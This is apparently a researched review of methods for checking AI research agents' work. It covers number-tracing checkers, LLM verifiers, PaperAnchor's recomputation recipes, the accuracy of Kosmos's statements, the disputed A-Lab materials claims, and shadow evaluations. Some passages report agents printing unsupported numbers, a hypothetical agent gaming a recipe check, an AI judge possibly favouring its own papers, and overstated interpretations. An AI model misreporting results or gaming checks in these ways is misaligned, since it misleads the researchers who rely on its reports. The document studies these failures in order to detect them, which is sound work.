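The earlier finding that a simple search of the files accepts 87–95% of unsupported numbers comes from these labelled samples. For example, 0.1000 appeared 24 times in one agent's files, but none of those entries was the result the paper described.

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, found the same problem in ten other research repositories, which each held between about 3,000 and 579,000 values. They altered every decimal number in the papers and searched for a match in the stored data. They found matches for 91% of the altered numbers and 95% of the originals, so this kind of search is almost useless for checking whether a number is right.

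### One number through the checker

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also tests whether a matching value describes the right thing. It contains no AI model, so it returns the same result every time. One of the papers they checked reports that the half-chain entropy, a measure of how strongly two halves of a quantum system are linked, rises to 0.8749 bits.

The checker collects the 160 characters surrounding a number in running text, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then lists as candidate sources all the values in the result files that round to 0.8749. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because finding a number in a note doesn't show that an experiment produced it. It also ignores matches in large blocks of raw data. It found two candidates for 0.8749.

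Next, the checker compares the words around the claim with each candidate's label and file name. The score is

shared words ÷ (√all distinct words × √words around the claim).

Suppose eight words surround a claim, a candidate's label has six words, and four words appear in both. That makes ten distinct words, so the score is 4 ÷ (√10 × √8), or about 0.45. With only one shared word, the score would be about 0.10, below the threshold of 0.12. The better candidate for 0.8749 was the value 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38.

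A high score can still be luck if the files contain hundreds of entropies with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. Here they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, skipping the reported value. Any decoy scoring 0.38 or more would have blocked certification. None did, so the checker certified the reported value.

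The same procedure flagged the 0.1000. The best of its 24 candidate sources was the configuration setting, which scored 0.11, so the checker marked the number "unattributed", meaning that the value exists but no source is convincing. People who labeled the numbers without seeing the checker's verdicts agreed with it in both cases.

### Why "not verified" does not mean "false"

Of the 85 labelled numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. In submissions the researchers had set aside for testing, 27 of 29 were. A reader can therefore rely fairly heavily on a certificate, but the checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a paper.

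Most of the numbers the checker doesn't certify are traceable too. In a paper with 100 results, it would leave about 77 uncertified. If the rate from the test submissions holds, 57% of those, or 44 numbers, have a proper source. Treating all 77 as false would wrongly reject those 44 to catch 33 unsupported ones.

The checker misses sound numbers for several reasons. A sentence that reports several results contains many words unrelated to any one of them, which lowers the match score. In a dense grid of similar results, a decoy may match as well as the true value. Sometimes a log line with a vague label scores higher than the correct entry.

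Rerunning an experiment can also fail for reasons unrelated to the claim. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that reported an image-quality score of 32.24, whereas the paper's auditing system obtained 30.66. The system could not run the whole procedure because a file that should have held the trained model contained a web page instead. It recorded the result as "blocked" rather than "mismatched", so a reviewer knows to look for the missing file before doubting the number.

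Low coverage also makes it risky to compare agents by the share of their numbers that the checker certifies. The average was 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but between 8% and 17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because in their labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents. At that rate, it could not certify 76% of all the numbers in a paper, so it must have found GPT-6 Astra's sources more easily, perhaps because the files had clearer labels. Some of the gap is probably due to labelling, although clear labels also help human readers.

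### An LLM verifier and a second judge

A language model can recognise a source even when the wording differs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the human labellers had seen for each number, namely its context and the three best candidates, and asked whether the number was traceable. These are the results for all 211 labelled numbers:

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Unsupported numbers accepted |
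|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 100% | 94% |
| LLM verifier | 95% | 36% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |

The LLM found nearly all the sound numbers but accepted almost three times as many unsupported ones as the checker. The two work well together. Of 129 numbers not used to tune the methods, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. A reader could accept the numbers that pass both and spend the time on the rest. The LLM's labels also help with the rest, since 80% of the uncertified numbers it labeled traceable were.

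LLMs disagree more when they judge a whole submission. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions using the benchmark's instructions and questions. Opus passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 submissions. Opus passed seven of the other eight, and Astra had passed the remaining one.

Nobody has settled which judge was right in those eight cases. Some of the disagreement may be chance, since Opus graded most of the submissions only once. When Lee and colleagues had each model grade the same 52 submissions four times, Opus gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 69% of them, and Astra did so for 87%. A changed answer to one question can move a paper across the pass mark and reverse its overall verdict.

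GPT-6 Astra may also have favoured its own papers, which it graded and placed first. The second judge also found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' submissions, which is some reassurance. Opus was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but the difference between the groups could easily be chance in such a small sample. The ranking of the developers is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 21 passes out of 135, which might have been much higher with another judge.

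### Recomputing each number during the writing

Both the checker and the LLM have to guess which entry the agent meant. An agent can remove much of that guesswork by recording its sources as it writes. The Kosmos system is designed to do this, and links each statement in its reports to a source. PaperAnchor applies this idea to numbers and also recomputes them.

For every number it adds or changes, the agent writes a "recipe", a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data, with a one-line description of the calculation. After each edit, PaperAnchor runs the recipe and alerts the agent if the result doesn't round to the printed number. The recipe must read data files that existed before the writing session, and it cannot contain the printed number. These rules stop an agent from creating a file to support a number it has already written.

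Nguyen and Bagci tested the method on 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. Two AI auditors agreed that 13 were wrong. Recomputation caught 12 of them, but a search for matching stored values caught only one. Both also flagged similar numbers of correct results, 24 and 22 out of 193. The search did badly partly because the agents often calculated new results that no file contained, such as an average over a different subset.

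The timing of the check also mattered. Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors across 24 drafts and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise the drafts. About three errors per paper remained whether the agent had no check or had permission to use one. None remained when PaperAnchor ran automatically after every edit. The agent corrected the errors even when it was told to keep the headline results favourable. The test was easy in one respect, because every planted error replaced a number that already had a working recipe.

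A recipe can also pass while calculating the wrong thing. In one paper, the agent reported 14 data series when only 12 were distinct, and the recipe passed because it also counted 14. An agent could likewise report the baseline's fidelity as its own method's and write a recipe that reads the baseline's file. A reader could at least compare the recipe's description with the sentence that reports the result.

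PaperAnchor needs the agent's cooperation from the beginning, so it is more useful to a team that runs its own agents. An outside reviewer would get more use from Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker, which works on finished papers and needs no preparation by the agent.

### What a traceable number does not prove

A number can have a clear source and still be wrong. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose program measured errors in separate segments of a dataset but divided them by the size of the whole dataset. The program ran normally and logged the wrong values, and the report matched the log, so a program that compared reports with logs missed the mistake. An OpenAI coding agent that read the code caught it in all three attempts, but Claude Sonnet missed it in all six. The comparison program also wrongly flagged a correct statement that one score was "1.4598 percentage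 points below" another, because the log recorded the difference as −1.4598.

A paper can describe its method incorrectly even when its numbers can be reproduced. Shen and colleagues examined 96 repositories produced by an automated research system. Rerunning the experiments gave the reported numbers in 33 of them, but in 8 of those 33 the code did not match the paper's claims. A researcher who implemented the method from such a paper would build something different from what the agent had tested.

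Knowing where a result came from also doesn't show how the agent chose it. If an agent reports the best of ten identical runs, as in the InnovationEval example, the result could pass both the checker and a recipe without either accounting for the other nine.

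## Kosmos: a report that links each statement to its source

PaperAnchor's recipes cover only numbers, but scientific reports also contain statements about causes and mechanisms. Kosmos, an AI system for analysing scientific data, attaches a source to every statement in its reports. The non-profit laboratory FutureHouse and its commercial spinout, Edison Scientific, presented the system in November 2025, along with a test of how many statements were accurate.

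### From a dataset to a report

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset of up to about five gigabytes and a research aim, such as explaining why certain neurons are vulnerable in old age. Kosmos then works in cycles, starting up to ten tasks in each. Some tasks go to an agent that analyses data by writing code, and others to an agent that searches the literature. Kosmos adds a summary of each task to a shared record, which its developers call a "world model", and uses that record to choose the next tasks. A paper that the literature agent finds can therefore lead to a new data analysis in the next cycle.

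A run lasts up to 12 hours, and the scientist can't intervene between cycles. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues report in *Kosmos* (2025) that in an average run the agents carry out 166 data analyses, write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes up three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims. Every claim links to a published paper or to a notebook, a file that shows the code of one analysis next to its output.

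The links save a doubtful reader from searching 42,000 lines of code, but they don't protect Kosmos itself from a bad summary. If one agent leaves a problem out of its summary, the later agents may never get that information, as in Trehan and Chopra's six-agent pipeline.

### How scientists checked 102 statements

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts had the report and the dataset but were instructed not to use the links as evidence. For a data-analysis statement, they wrote their own analysis and checked whether it supported the central idea, even if the exact numbers differed. For a literature statement, they searched for papers themselves. For an interpretation, they did no analysis, assumed the underlying results were correct, and judged only whether the conclusion was a reasonable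 inference.

The published percentages imply these counts:

| Kind of statement | Checked | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The gap between interpretation and the other two kinds is still unlikely to be due to chance alone. At the overall rate, an expert would reject about five claims in a discovery with 25, and the reader wouldn't know which ones.

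Repeating the analysis is a better test than opening the link, because a reader may overlook a mistake in the notebook. In one refuted statement, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between a type of membrane fat and a small molecule called carnosine in mouse brains, and the linked code did produce that result. The expert found only a weak correlation that could easily be chance, and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

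But the experts ignored the links, and a true statement can cite the wrong paper, so the test doesn't show how often a link supports its statement.

### Why interpretation fares worst

The 57.9% figure is generous because the experts assumed the underlying results were correct. Data-analysis results hold up 85.5% of the time. If an interpretation depends on one such result and the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both the result and the inference are sound is about 50%. With two results, the chance is 42%.

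One rejected interpretation came from a study of mice whose brains tolerate injury better when cooled. The researchers had activated neurons that lower body temperature, then let one group of mice cool and kept another warm. Kosmos calculated that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of certain membrane fats in the cooled mice, 30.0% in the warm ones and 30.6% in untreated mice. From this one-point difference between the cooled and warm mice, Kosmos concluded that the brain was remodelling its membranes in a way that could help them keep working in the cold.

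The expert objected that the untreated mice's average fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. The difference might also be too small to affect how a membrane works. A reader could trace all three averages to a notebook, but no notebook contained a measurement of whether the membranes worked better.

An expert accepted another interpretation from the same study. Two substances had risen together only in the cooled mice, and Kosmos attributed this to temperature rather than to the activated neurons. The same neurons were activated in the warm group, so the experiment had already ruled out neuron activation alone as the cause. A link shows where a result came from, but readers also need to know what else could have produced it before they can judge an interpretation.

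Kosmos can also go wrong by joining two facts that each have a source. While studying heart scarring, it identified a DNA variant in a stretch of the gene SOD2 that helps control how much protein cells make. Published work shows that a regulatory molecule, miR-222, binds somewhere in that stretch. Kosmos proposed that the variant disrupts this binding, but the published work gives no exact position, and the variant lies outside every binding site predicted in current databases.

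Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos probably interprets results badly because it treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The evaluators also noticed that its claims tend to be too strong. Both explanations fit the membrane example.

One remedy is to label interpretations. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) uses a rule that an AI writer must put its interpretations in marked blocks and cite a figure, a table or the dataset's statistics for everything else. In the Kosmos sample, such labels would have directed readers to 19 statements containing 8 of the 21 errors. Checking so few statements would be worthwhile, but the other 13 errors are in statements that look purely factual.

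A system can also narrow the claim itself. Wang and colleagues' system, Xcientist, lacked matched tests for every component of a method, so it limited its conclusion to the method as a whole. Under the same rule, Kosmos would have reported a one-point difference in fats and drawn no further conclusion.

### From mouse neurons to a claim about ageing

The developers present one discovery as new and clinically relevant. It concerns the entorhinal cortex, a brain region where the protein tau builds up early in Alzheimer's disease. Before the run, academic collaborators dissected the brains of 23 mice aged 6 to 28 months, measured gene activity in individual cell nuclei, removed poor-quality data and labelled the cell types. They also told Kosmos which neurons to compare and asked what made the entorhinal ones vulnerable.

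Kosmos found that in old mice the gene *Atp10a* was more active in entorhinal neurons than in neurons from a more resilient region. It found in the literature that the gene encodes a flippase, an enzyme that moves fat molecules from the outer to the inner side of a cell's membrane. The gene's activity in entorhinal neurons fell with age. Kosmos tested whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them had declined too.

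Flippases keep phosphatidylserine on the inside of the cell membrane. When this molecule is exposed on the outside, it acts as an "eat-me" signal to microglia, the cells that clear debris in the brain. Kosmos checked the microglia and found that their genes for engulfing other cells had become more active. It concluded that ageing entorhinal neurons lose their flippases, display the signal and become targets for microglia.

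After the run, the researchers had Edison's own data-analysis agent test this hypothesis. Five attempts on the original data supported it, as did five on mouse data from another research group, although the effects there were smaller. Four of five attempts on human brain data from an early stage of Alzheimer's also supported it.

Repeating the analysis on the original data shows only that the calculation is repeatable. The other two datasets are better evidence that flippase genes become less active. But all three record gene activity, so they don't show whether phosphatidylserine reached the surface of the neurons or whether microglia removed those neurons. In Kosmos's starting observation, the vulnerable neurons in old mice still had more *Atp10a* activity than the resilient ones, so its explanation works only if the decline in activity matters more than the level.

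Settling this requires laboratory work, which the developers' announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), described as under way. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts such work with mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result may only partly answer the question.

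People intervened more heavily in some of the other six discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues present. For one on Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but the researchers preferred the account it had produced by cycle 8. They wrote new titles and summaries for those findings, then had Kosmos generate the final report from them. In a study of solar cells, the researchers warned Kosmos in its instructions that it had previously miscalculated one measure. For three discoveries, preliminary runs had given different results depending on how people prepared the data. The published reports therefore don't reliably show what a new user would get from a single run.

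### Six months of work in a day

The developers' best-known claim is that one Kosmos run does about six months of a scientist's work. It comes from a survey of seven scientists who had supplied research aims and received the results. They estimated how long their laboratories would have needed to reach similar findings without AI, including reading, thinking and analysis. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49. These were estimates of calendar time, during which a laboratory may also be working on other things. Collaborators who evaluated Kosmos's output are also among the paper's authors, so they had some stake in the result.

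A separate calculation gave 4.1 months. It allowed 15 minutes for each of 1,500 papers (375 hours) and two hours for each of 166 data analyses (332 hours), at 174 working hours a month. Reading accounts for more than half of the total, but a scientist who knew the field might open only a tenth of those papers, which would reduce the estimate to about two months. The method also fully counts work that led nowhere, and Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that Kosmos "often goes down rabbit holes".

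The Kosmos paper calls human estimates of time saved "intrinsically suspect" but defends the figure with another comparison. Kosmos reproduced three findings that had each taken people about four months. The paper concedes that it is unclear how much of those four months the scientists spent on each finding.

None of these estimates subtracts the time needed to check the report. Mitchener and colleagues say that checking takes considerable time and depends on expert knowledge. A program like Alfaqeeh and colleagues' could trace some of the numbers, but Mitchener and colleagues know of no automatic way to judge reliably whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

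The Kosmos paper's assumptions give a rough idea of how long it would take to check a report. A report with three or four discoveries contains 75 to 100 claims. If the mix of claims is the same as in the evaluation, repeating every analysis at two hours each and reading one paper for every literature claim would take 86 to 115 hours, or two to three working weeks. The scientist would still have to judge the interpretations. That is far less than the estimated four months a scientist would need to do the work, so Kosmos could save a lot of time even with thorough checking. But a run cost $200 at launch, and a user who pays so little for a report may be reluctant to spend weeks checking it.

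Later versions of the claim omit the caveats. FutureHouse says on its website that its AI scientist can do in one day what takes people six months. Edison Scientific advertises six months of research in a day "with 80% reproducibility". The 80% appears to be the overall accuracy figure, which includes interpretations that the experts judged without reproducing anything.

### Outside tests and the developers' response

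*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), a small independent test of Kosmos, re-examined three of its hypotheses about radiation by comparing the genes Kosmos had chosen with thousands of random ones. One hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a gene that reacts to DNA damage. Across four cell lines, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets showed a relationship at least as strong. Four cell lines could hardly have established the claim, because they can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect correlation between two rankings, positive or negative, occurs by chance one time in twelve.

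Another hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes could predict the return of prostate cancer. The set ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random gene sets, but 37% of random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as widely. Nusrat and Nusrat call this result uncertain.

Nusrat and Nusrat consider one claim well supported, that activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. The correlation was 0.70 across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. This verdict may be too generous, because 0.39% of a list of 10,000 genes is 39 genes, and a system that searched the whole list would very probably find a predictor this strong. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same data as Kosmos, so the claim still needs a test on new cell lines. They rejected a companion claim about the gene OGT, which did no better than many random genes.

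In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, researchers asked Kosmos what predicts whether patients with inflammatory diseases will fail to respond to treatment. It worked for about seven hours on 94 subtasks. On patient groups left out of training, the models it tested scored 0.510, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Kosmos still named several genes as possible markers of resistance, and these overlapped substantially with the researchers' own list. The overlap is only mildly encouraging because both lists came from the same data. Claude Opus 4.8 also failed to predict across studies and reported this plainly.

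Public criticism has been more general. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, published in January 2026, includes Kosmos among systems that critics fear could flood science with untrustworthy results. In it, Shah, who helped audit The AI Scientist v2, again called for journals to examine logs and code. Kosmos's links would make that easier. FutureHouse did not respond to Undark's request for comment.

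Edison Scientific has since replaced the design that sent tasks to specialised agents, now called "Legacy Kosmos", with a single kind of agent that does everything by writing code. The 2025 accuracy figures therefore describe the older system, and the new one may well do better. In June, Edison Scientific (2026) announced a partnership with Population Health Partners to found biotechnology companies, using Kosmos to identify opportunities and advance drug programmes. Choosing a drug target depends heavily on interpretation, so the accuracy of the new system's interpretations matters more to these companies than its overall accuracy.

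## A-Lab: disputed identification of new materials

Kosmos analyses data that people have collected, and it is weakest at interpreting the results. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, which predates today's language-model agents, had a similar weakness with data it produced itself. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products, while machine-learning models suggest recipes and identify what was made. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Within days, a chemist argued publicly that the A-Lab had misidentified many of them.

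### From a computed crystal to the next recipe

Szymanski and colleagues chose their targets from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals. They looked for compounds that should be stable according to calculations but had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a standard catalogue of crystals that people have made and measured.

A model trained on about 33,000 published procedures proposed up to five recipes for each target material, mostly by finding similar known materials and borrowing their ingredients. A second model proposed the heating temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. Software used the scan to estimate which substances the sample contained and in what proportions. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the search for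 that target ended. Otherwise, another program worked out which ingredients had reacted with each other and chose a recipe that avoided the unhelpful reactions.

The loop worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The first recipes kept producing calcium phosphate and iron phosphate, which would release very little energy by reacting further, so the program tried other combinations of ingredients. One combination formed an intermediate with almost ten times as much energy left to release, and further heating gave a sample that was 75% target compound, according to Szymanski and colleagues' supplement.

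This worked because the software identified the intermediates well enough to choose the next step. If it misread a scan, the program could plan around a reaction that never happened, or stop trying to make a target before the laboratory had made it.

### How an X-ray pattern identifies a powder

The atoms in a crystal repeat in a regular arrangement, so they lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers cancel out at most angles but reinforce each other at a few. Bragg's law gives those angles:

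wavelength = 2 × layer spacing × sin θ

Here θ is half the angle by which the beam changes direction. A scan of a powder shows a series of peaks. Their positions depend on the distances between layers of atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. With a common X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), layers 4.20 ångströms apart can produce a peak where the beam changes direction by 21.1°.

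To identify a powder, a chemist proposes a crystal structure and calculates the diffraction pattern it would produce. The chemist then adjusts details such as the spacing between atoms until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one, a process called Rietveld refinement. Many samples are mixtures, so the calculation may need to include several structures.

The A-Lab automated this work in two stages. An ensemble of 100 neural networks voted on which substances were present, then a second program refined the fit. Szymanski and colleagues trained the second program by rewarding it for reducing a single number, the mismatch between the two curves. They trained it on only eight scans, all of samples of one compound, lithium manganese oxide. They tested it on three mixtures of two simple substances, although the A-Lab's targets contained as many as six elements.

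### What the re-analysis rejected

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, first raised his objections on social media. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined him for a fuller analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 compounds, which were the 41 in the headline claim and two that the Berkeley team had obtained by regrinding or reheating samples by hand. They found significant problems with 42 of them. In 36 of the 43, the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample. These are the faults they counted in those 36, and some compounds had more than one:

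| Fault | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| Calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| Structure in the data files differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Compound is already in the literature | 3 |

The poor fits are the easiest to see. For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the A-Lab's model left many significant peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were unreacted ingredients. A third was a disordered version of the target, but it made up only 21% of the sample, below the A-Lab's 50% threshold.

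A program that only reduces the overall mismatch can miss such problems. A slightly wrong peak shape and a missing peak may add the same amount to the mismatch, but the missing peak is much more serious. It may come from another substance or mean that the whole structure is wrong.

Even when the fit is good, atomic disorder makes the identification doubtful. In many crystals, two elements share the same set of positions at random. The calculations behind the Materials Project need a definite atom in each position, so the database contains only ordered structures. An ordered version of a known disordered material can therefore look like an undiscovered compound.

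Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. In the predicted crystal, layers containing both magnesium and nickel alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. This arrangement repeats every 4.20 ångströms, which should produce a peak at 21.1°. If the metals are mixed at random, every layer is the same on average, so the repeat distance halves and the peak disappears. The A-Lab's scan has no peak there. The size of the crystal's repeating unit is also about a quarter of the way from that of pure magnesium oxide to that of pure nickel oxide, as expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. The sample had the right composition, but chemists had already studied such random mixtures for many years.

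For some targets, the X-ray scan could not have shown whether the atoms were ordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and antimony has only one more electron than tin (51 versus 50), so swapping the two barely changes the pattern. Leeman and colleagues judged that ordering would be very difficult to detect in three of the five lead-antimony oxides on the list. Chemists had described all five in disordered form in the 1980s. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal ordering is at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

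Leeman and colleagues accepted that the laboratory had made three of its targets, a success rate of 5%. All three had appeared in the literature between 2021 and 2023. One was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the only compound whose identification they did not dispute. Mineralogists reported it as a natural mineral after Szymanski and colleagues submitted their paper.

They concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. This is best read as a judgment about the evidence, because they put the burden of proof on whoever claims a discovery and see no reason to infer a new substance when known ones explain a scan adequately. Their own fits also have limits, since they had to reconstruct the data from published plots and matched some compounds to known substances without a full refinement.

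It is unclear whether A-Lab made CaNi(PO₃)₄. The compound's predicted diffraction pattern is almost identical to that of a known nickel phosphate, so the scan can't show whether any calcium entered the crystal. If it did, the compound may be new, because the Berkeley team later searched the literature and found no earlier report of it. Measuring the composition of the crystals themselves could help settle the question.

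### What the Berkeley team conceded and defended

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable answer to complaints about the quality of the fits, but it does not support the claim that the lab discovered new materials. That claim depends on what the samples contained, whoever analysed them.

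Ceder also defended the claim that the A-Lab had made the intended compounds. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, his new evidence showed that the compounds contained the right ingredients. Such evidence is weak on its own, because an unreacted mixture or a disordered crystal would also contain the right elements.

A formal correction followed in January 2026, after reviewers had assessed a manual re-analysis of the scans.

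| | 2023 paper | Corrected paper |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attempted | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | None | 4 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Earlier reports of the targets | None known for 52 targets | Same or closely related compositions reported for many |

The team largely conceded the criticism about novelty. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They also removed one compound they had mistakenly included in the training data.

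The A-Lab team still defends the other 36 identifications. In the re-analysis, the team checked whether any known substance could explain each scan, as critics had said it should. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* reports that in all 36 cases, only fits that included the target were satisfactory. For the four inconclusive compounds, the team could not distinguish the target's pattern from those of known substances.

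Much of the difference between 36 successes and three comes from how each side defines success. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the sample contains a partially disordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues reject this because ordering can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties, and because the disordered version was usually already known. So only the Berkeley team counts the Mg₃NiO₄ sample as a success, though both sides can agree that it is a random mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides.

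Other disagreements are about what the sample contains. For K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, Leeman and colleagues fitted the scan with a known titanium phosphate and separate chromium oxide. If they are right, at least some of the chromium did not enter the target crystal, and a broader definition of success would not resolve the disagreement.

Later summaries have blurred these distinctions. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) reports a 12% misattribution rate, apparently counting all five compounds that the team removed from its total, although four of them were inconclusive rather than wrong. On PubMed Central, a free archive of research papers, a one-line summary of the corrected article still says that the A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds".

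### How laboratories check identifications now

Automated analysis has improved since 2023. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that searches combinations of known substances and tests the promising ones against the whole scan, so it considers rival explanations from the start. In its developers' tests, the program matched a human expert at identifying the substances in a sample. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab group's updated framework flags ambiguous results for an expert to review.

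Some projects have people check every result before release. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of reactions from an autonomous laboratory, researchers reviewed each refinement that Dara proposed and redid the wrong ones by hand. Two experts also evaluated each scan independently. The dataset includes refinements for 1,351 scans, so this took a lot of skilled work. Leeman and colleagues had warned that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if it has to wait for people to analyse its samples.

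Checking the analysis only after the experiments protects the published results, but not the decisions the agents make along the way. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes language-model agents working on materials that conduct lithium ions, with Dara analysing the scans. Researchers rechecked every scan after the experiments. Dara had found the main substances in all of them, but it had missed some minor impurities and sometimes matched several versions of a structure to a single peak. These mistakes could have affected the agents' choices. However, the agents saw how well each of Dara's models fitted the scan, which gave them some reason to doubt a bad result.

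Even a correct identification doesn't show that a material is new. MatterGen, Microsoft's AI model for generating crystal structures, proposed an ordered form of TaCr₂O₆. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) recounts that researchers who tried to make it got a disordered version instead, which chemists had first made in 1971. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) therefore advises against automatically calling a predicted ordered crystal new if it is related to a known disordered one. Listing every possible ordering of every known disordered material would take too much computing, so *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees* uses relationships between the crystals' symmetries to find likely relatives.

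*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) reports attempts to make 34 compounds that databases listed as stable or very nearly so. Three formed previously unreported ordered structures. A fourth had a new structure, although its composition had been in the literature since 1974. The results show that a prediction of stability is weak evidence that a laboratory will obtain a new material. They don't establish the A-Lab's true success rate, because these compounds suited arc melting, a different method from the A-Lab's heating of powders.

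## Shadow evaluations: papers graded by experts on the same question

The chemists who challenged the A-Lab already knew many of its compounds from the literature, but people who read an agent's report seldom know its subject that well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, then asked the papers' authors, who knew the subject well, to grade the results like conference submissions. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper.

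Ordinary peer review would have been less informative. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the one that was accepted.

### Two questions and six days

One paper, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about the "personas" of language models, stable patterns of behaviour such as formality or caution. Training a model to be more formal changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A researcher can treat that change as a direction in which to move the weights. The agent had to find out whether such directions can control a persona, whether they work in combination, and whether they affect behaviour the training did not target.

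The other question, from a University of Toronto team, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without any visible sign when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change harmlessly. The agent could inspect the model's inner workings but did not have the correct answers for the new data.

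Both projects used Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source program for agents. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for GPUs, and internet access. The agents had five days to finish, and Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by one day. They also fixed a software bug and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly, but nobody helped with the research.

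| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The literature reviews impressed the graders, who also found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. They were interested in the Personas agent's minor finding that a model trained to imitate only the style of a badly behaved model did not then behave badly. The engineering went better than expected. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about likely failures had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except the OpenClaw bug.

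### Five recurring failures

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five reasons why so much working code led to so little:

- Poor judgment about what a publishable paper needs. Both agents relied on small or artificial data and settled on a conclusion before the evidence justified it.
- Uncreative responses to flaws in the design. When a result was weak, the agents narrowed the claim instead of devising a stronger test.
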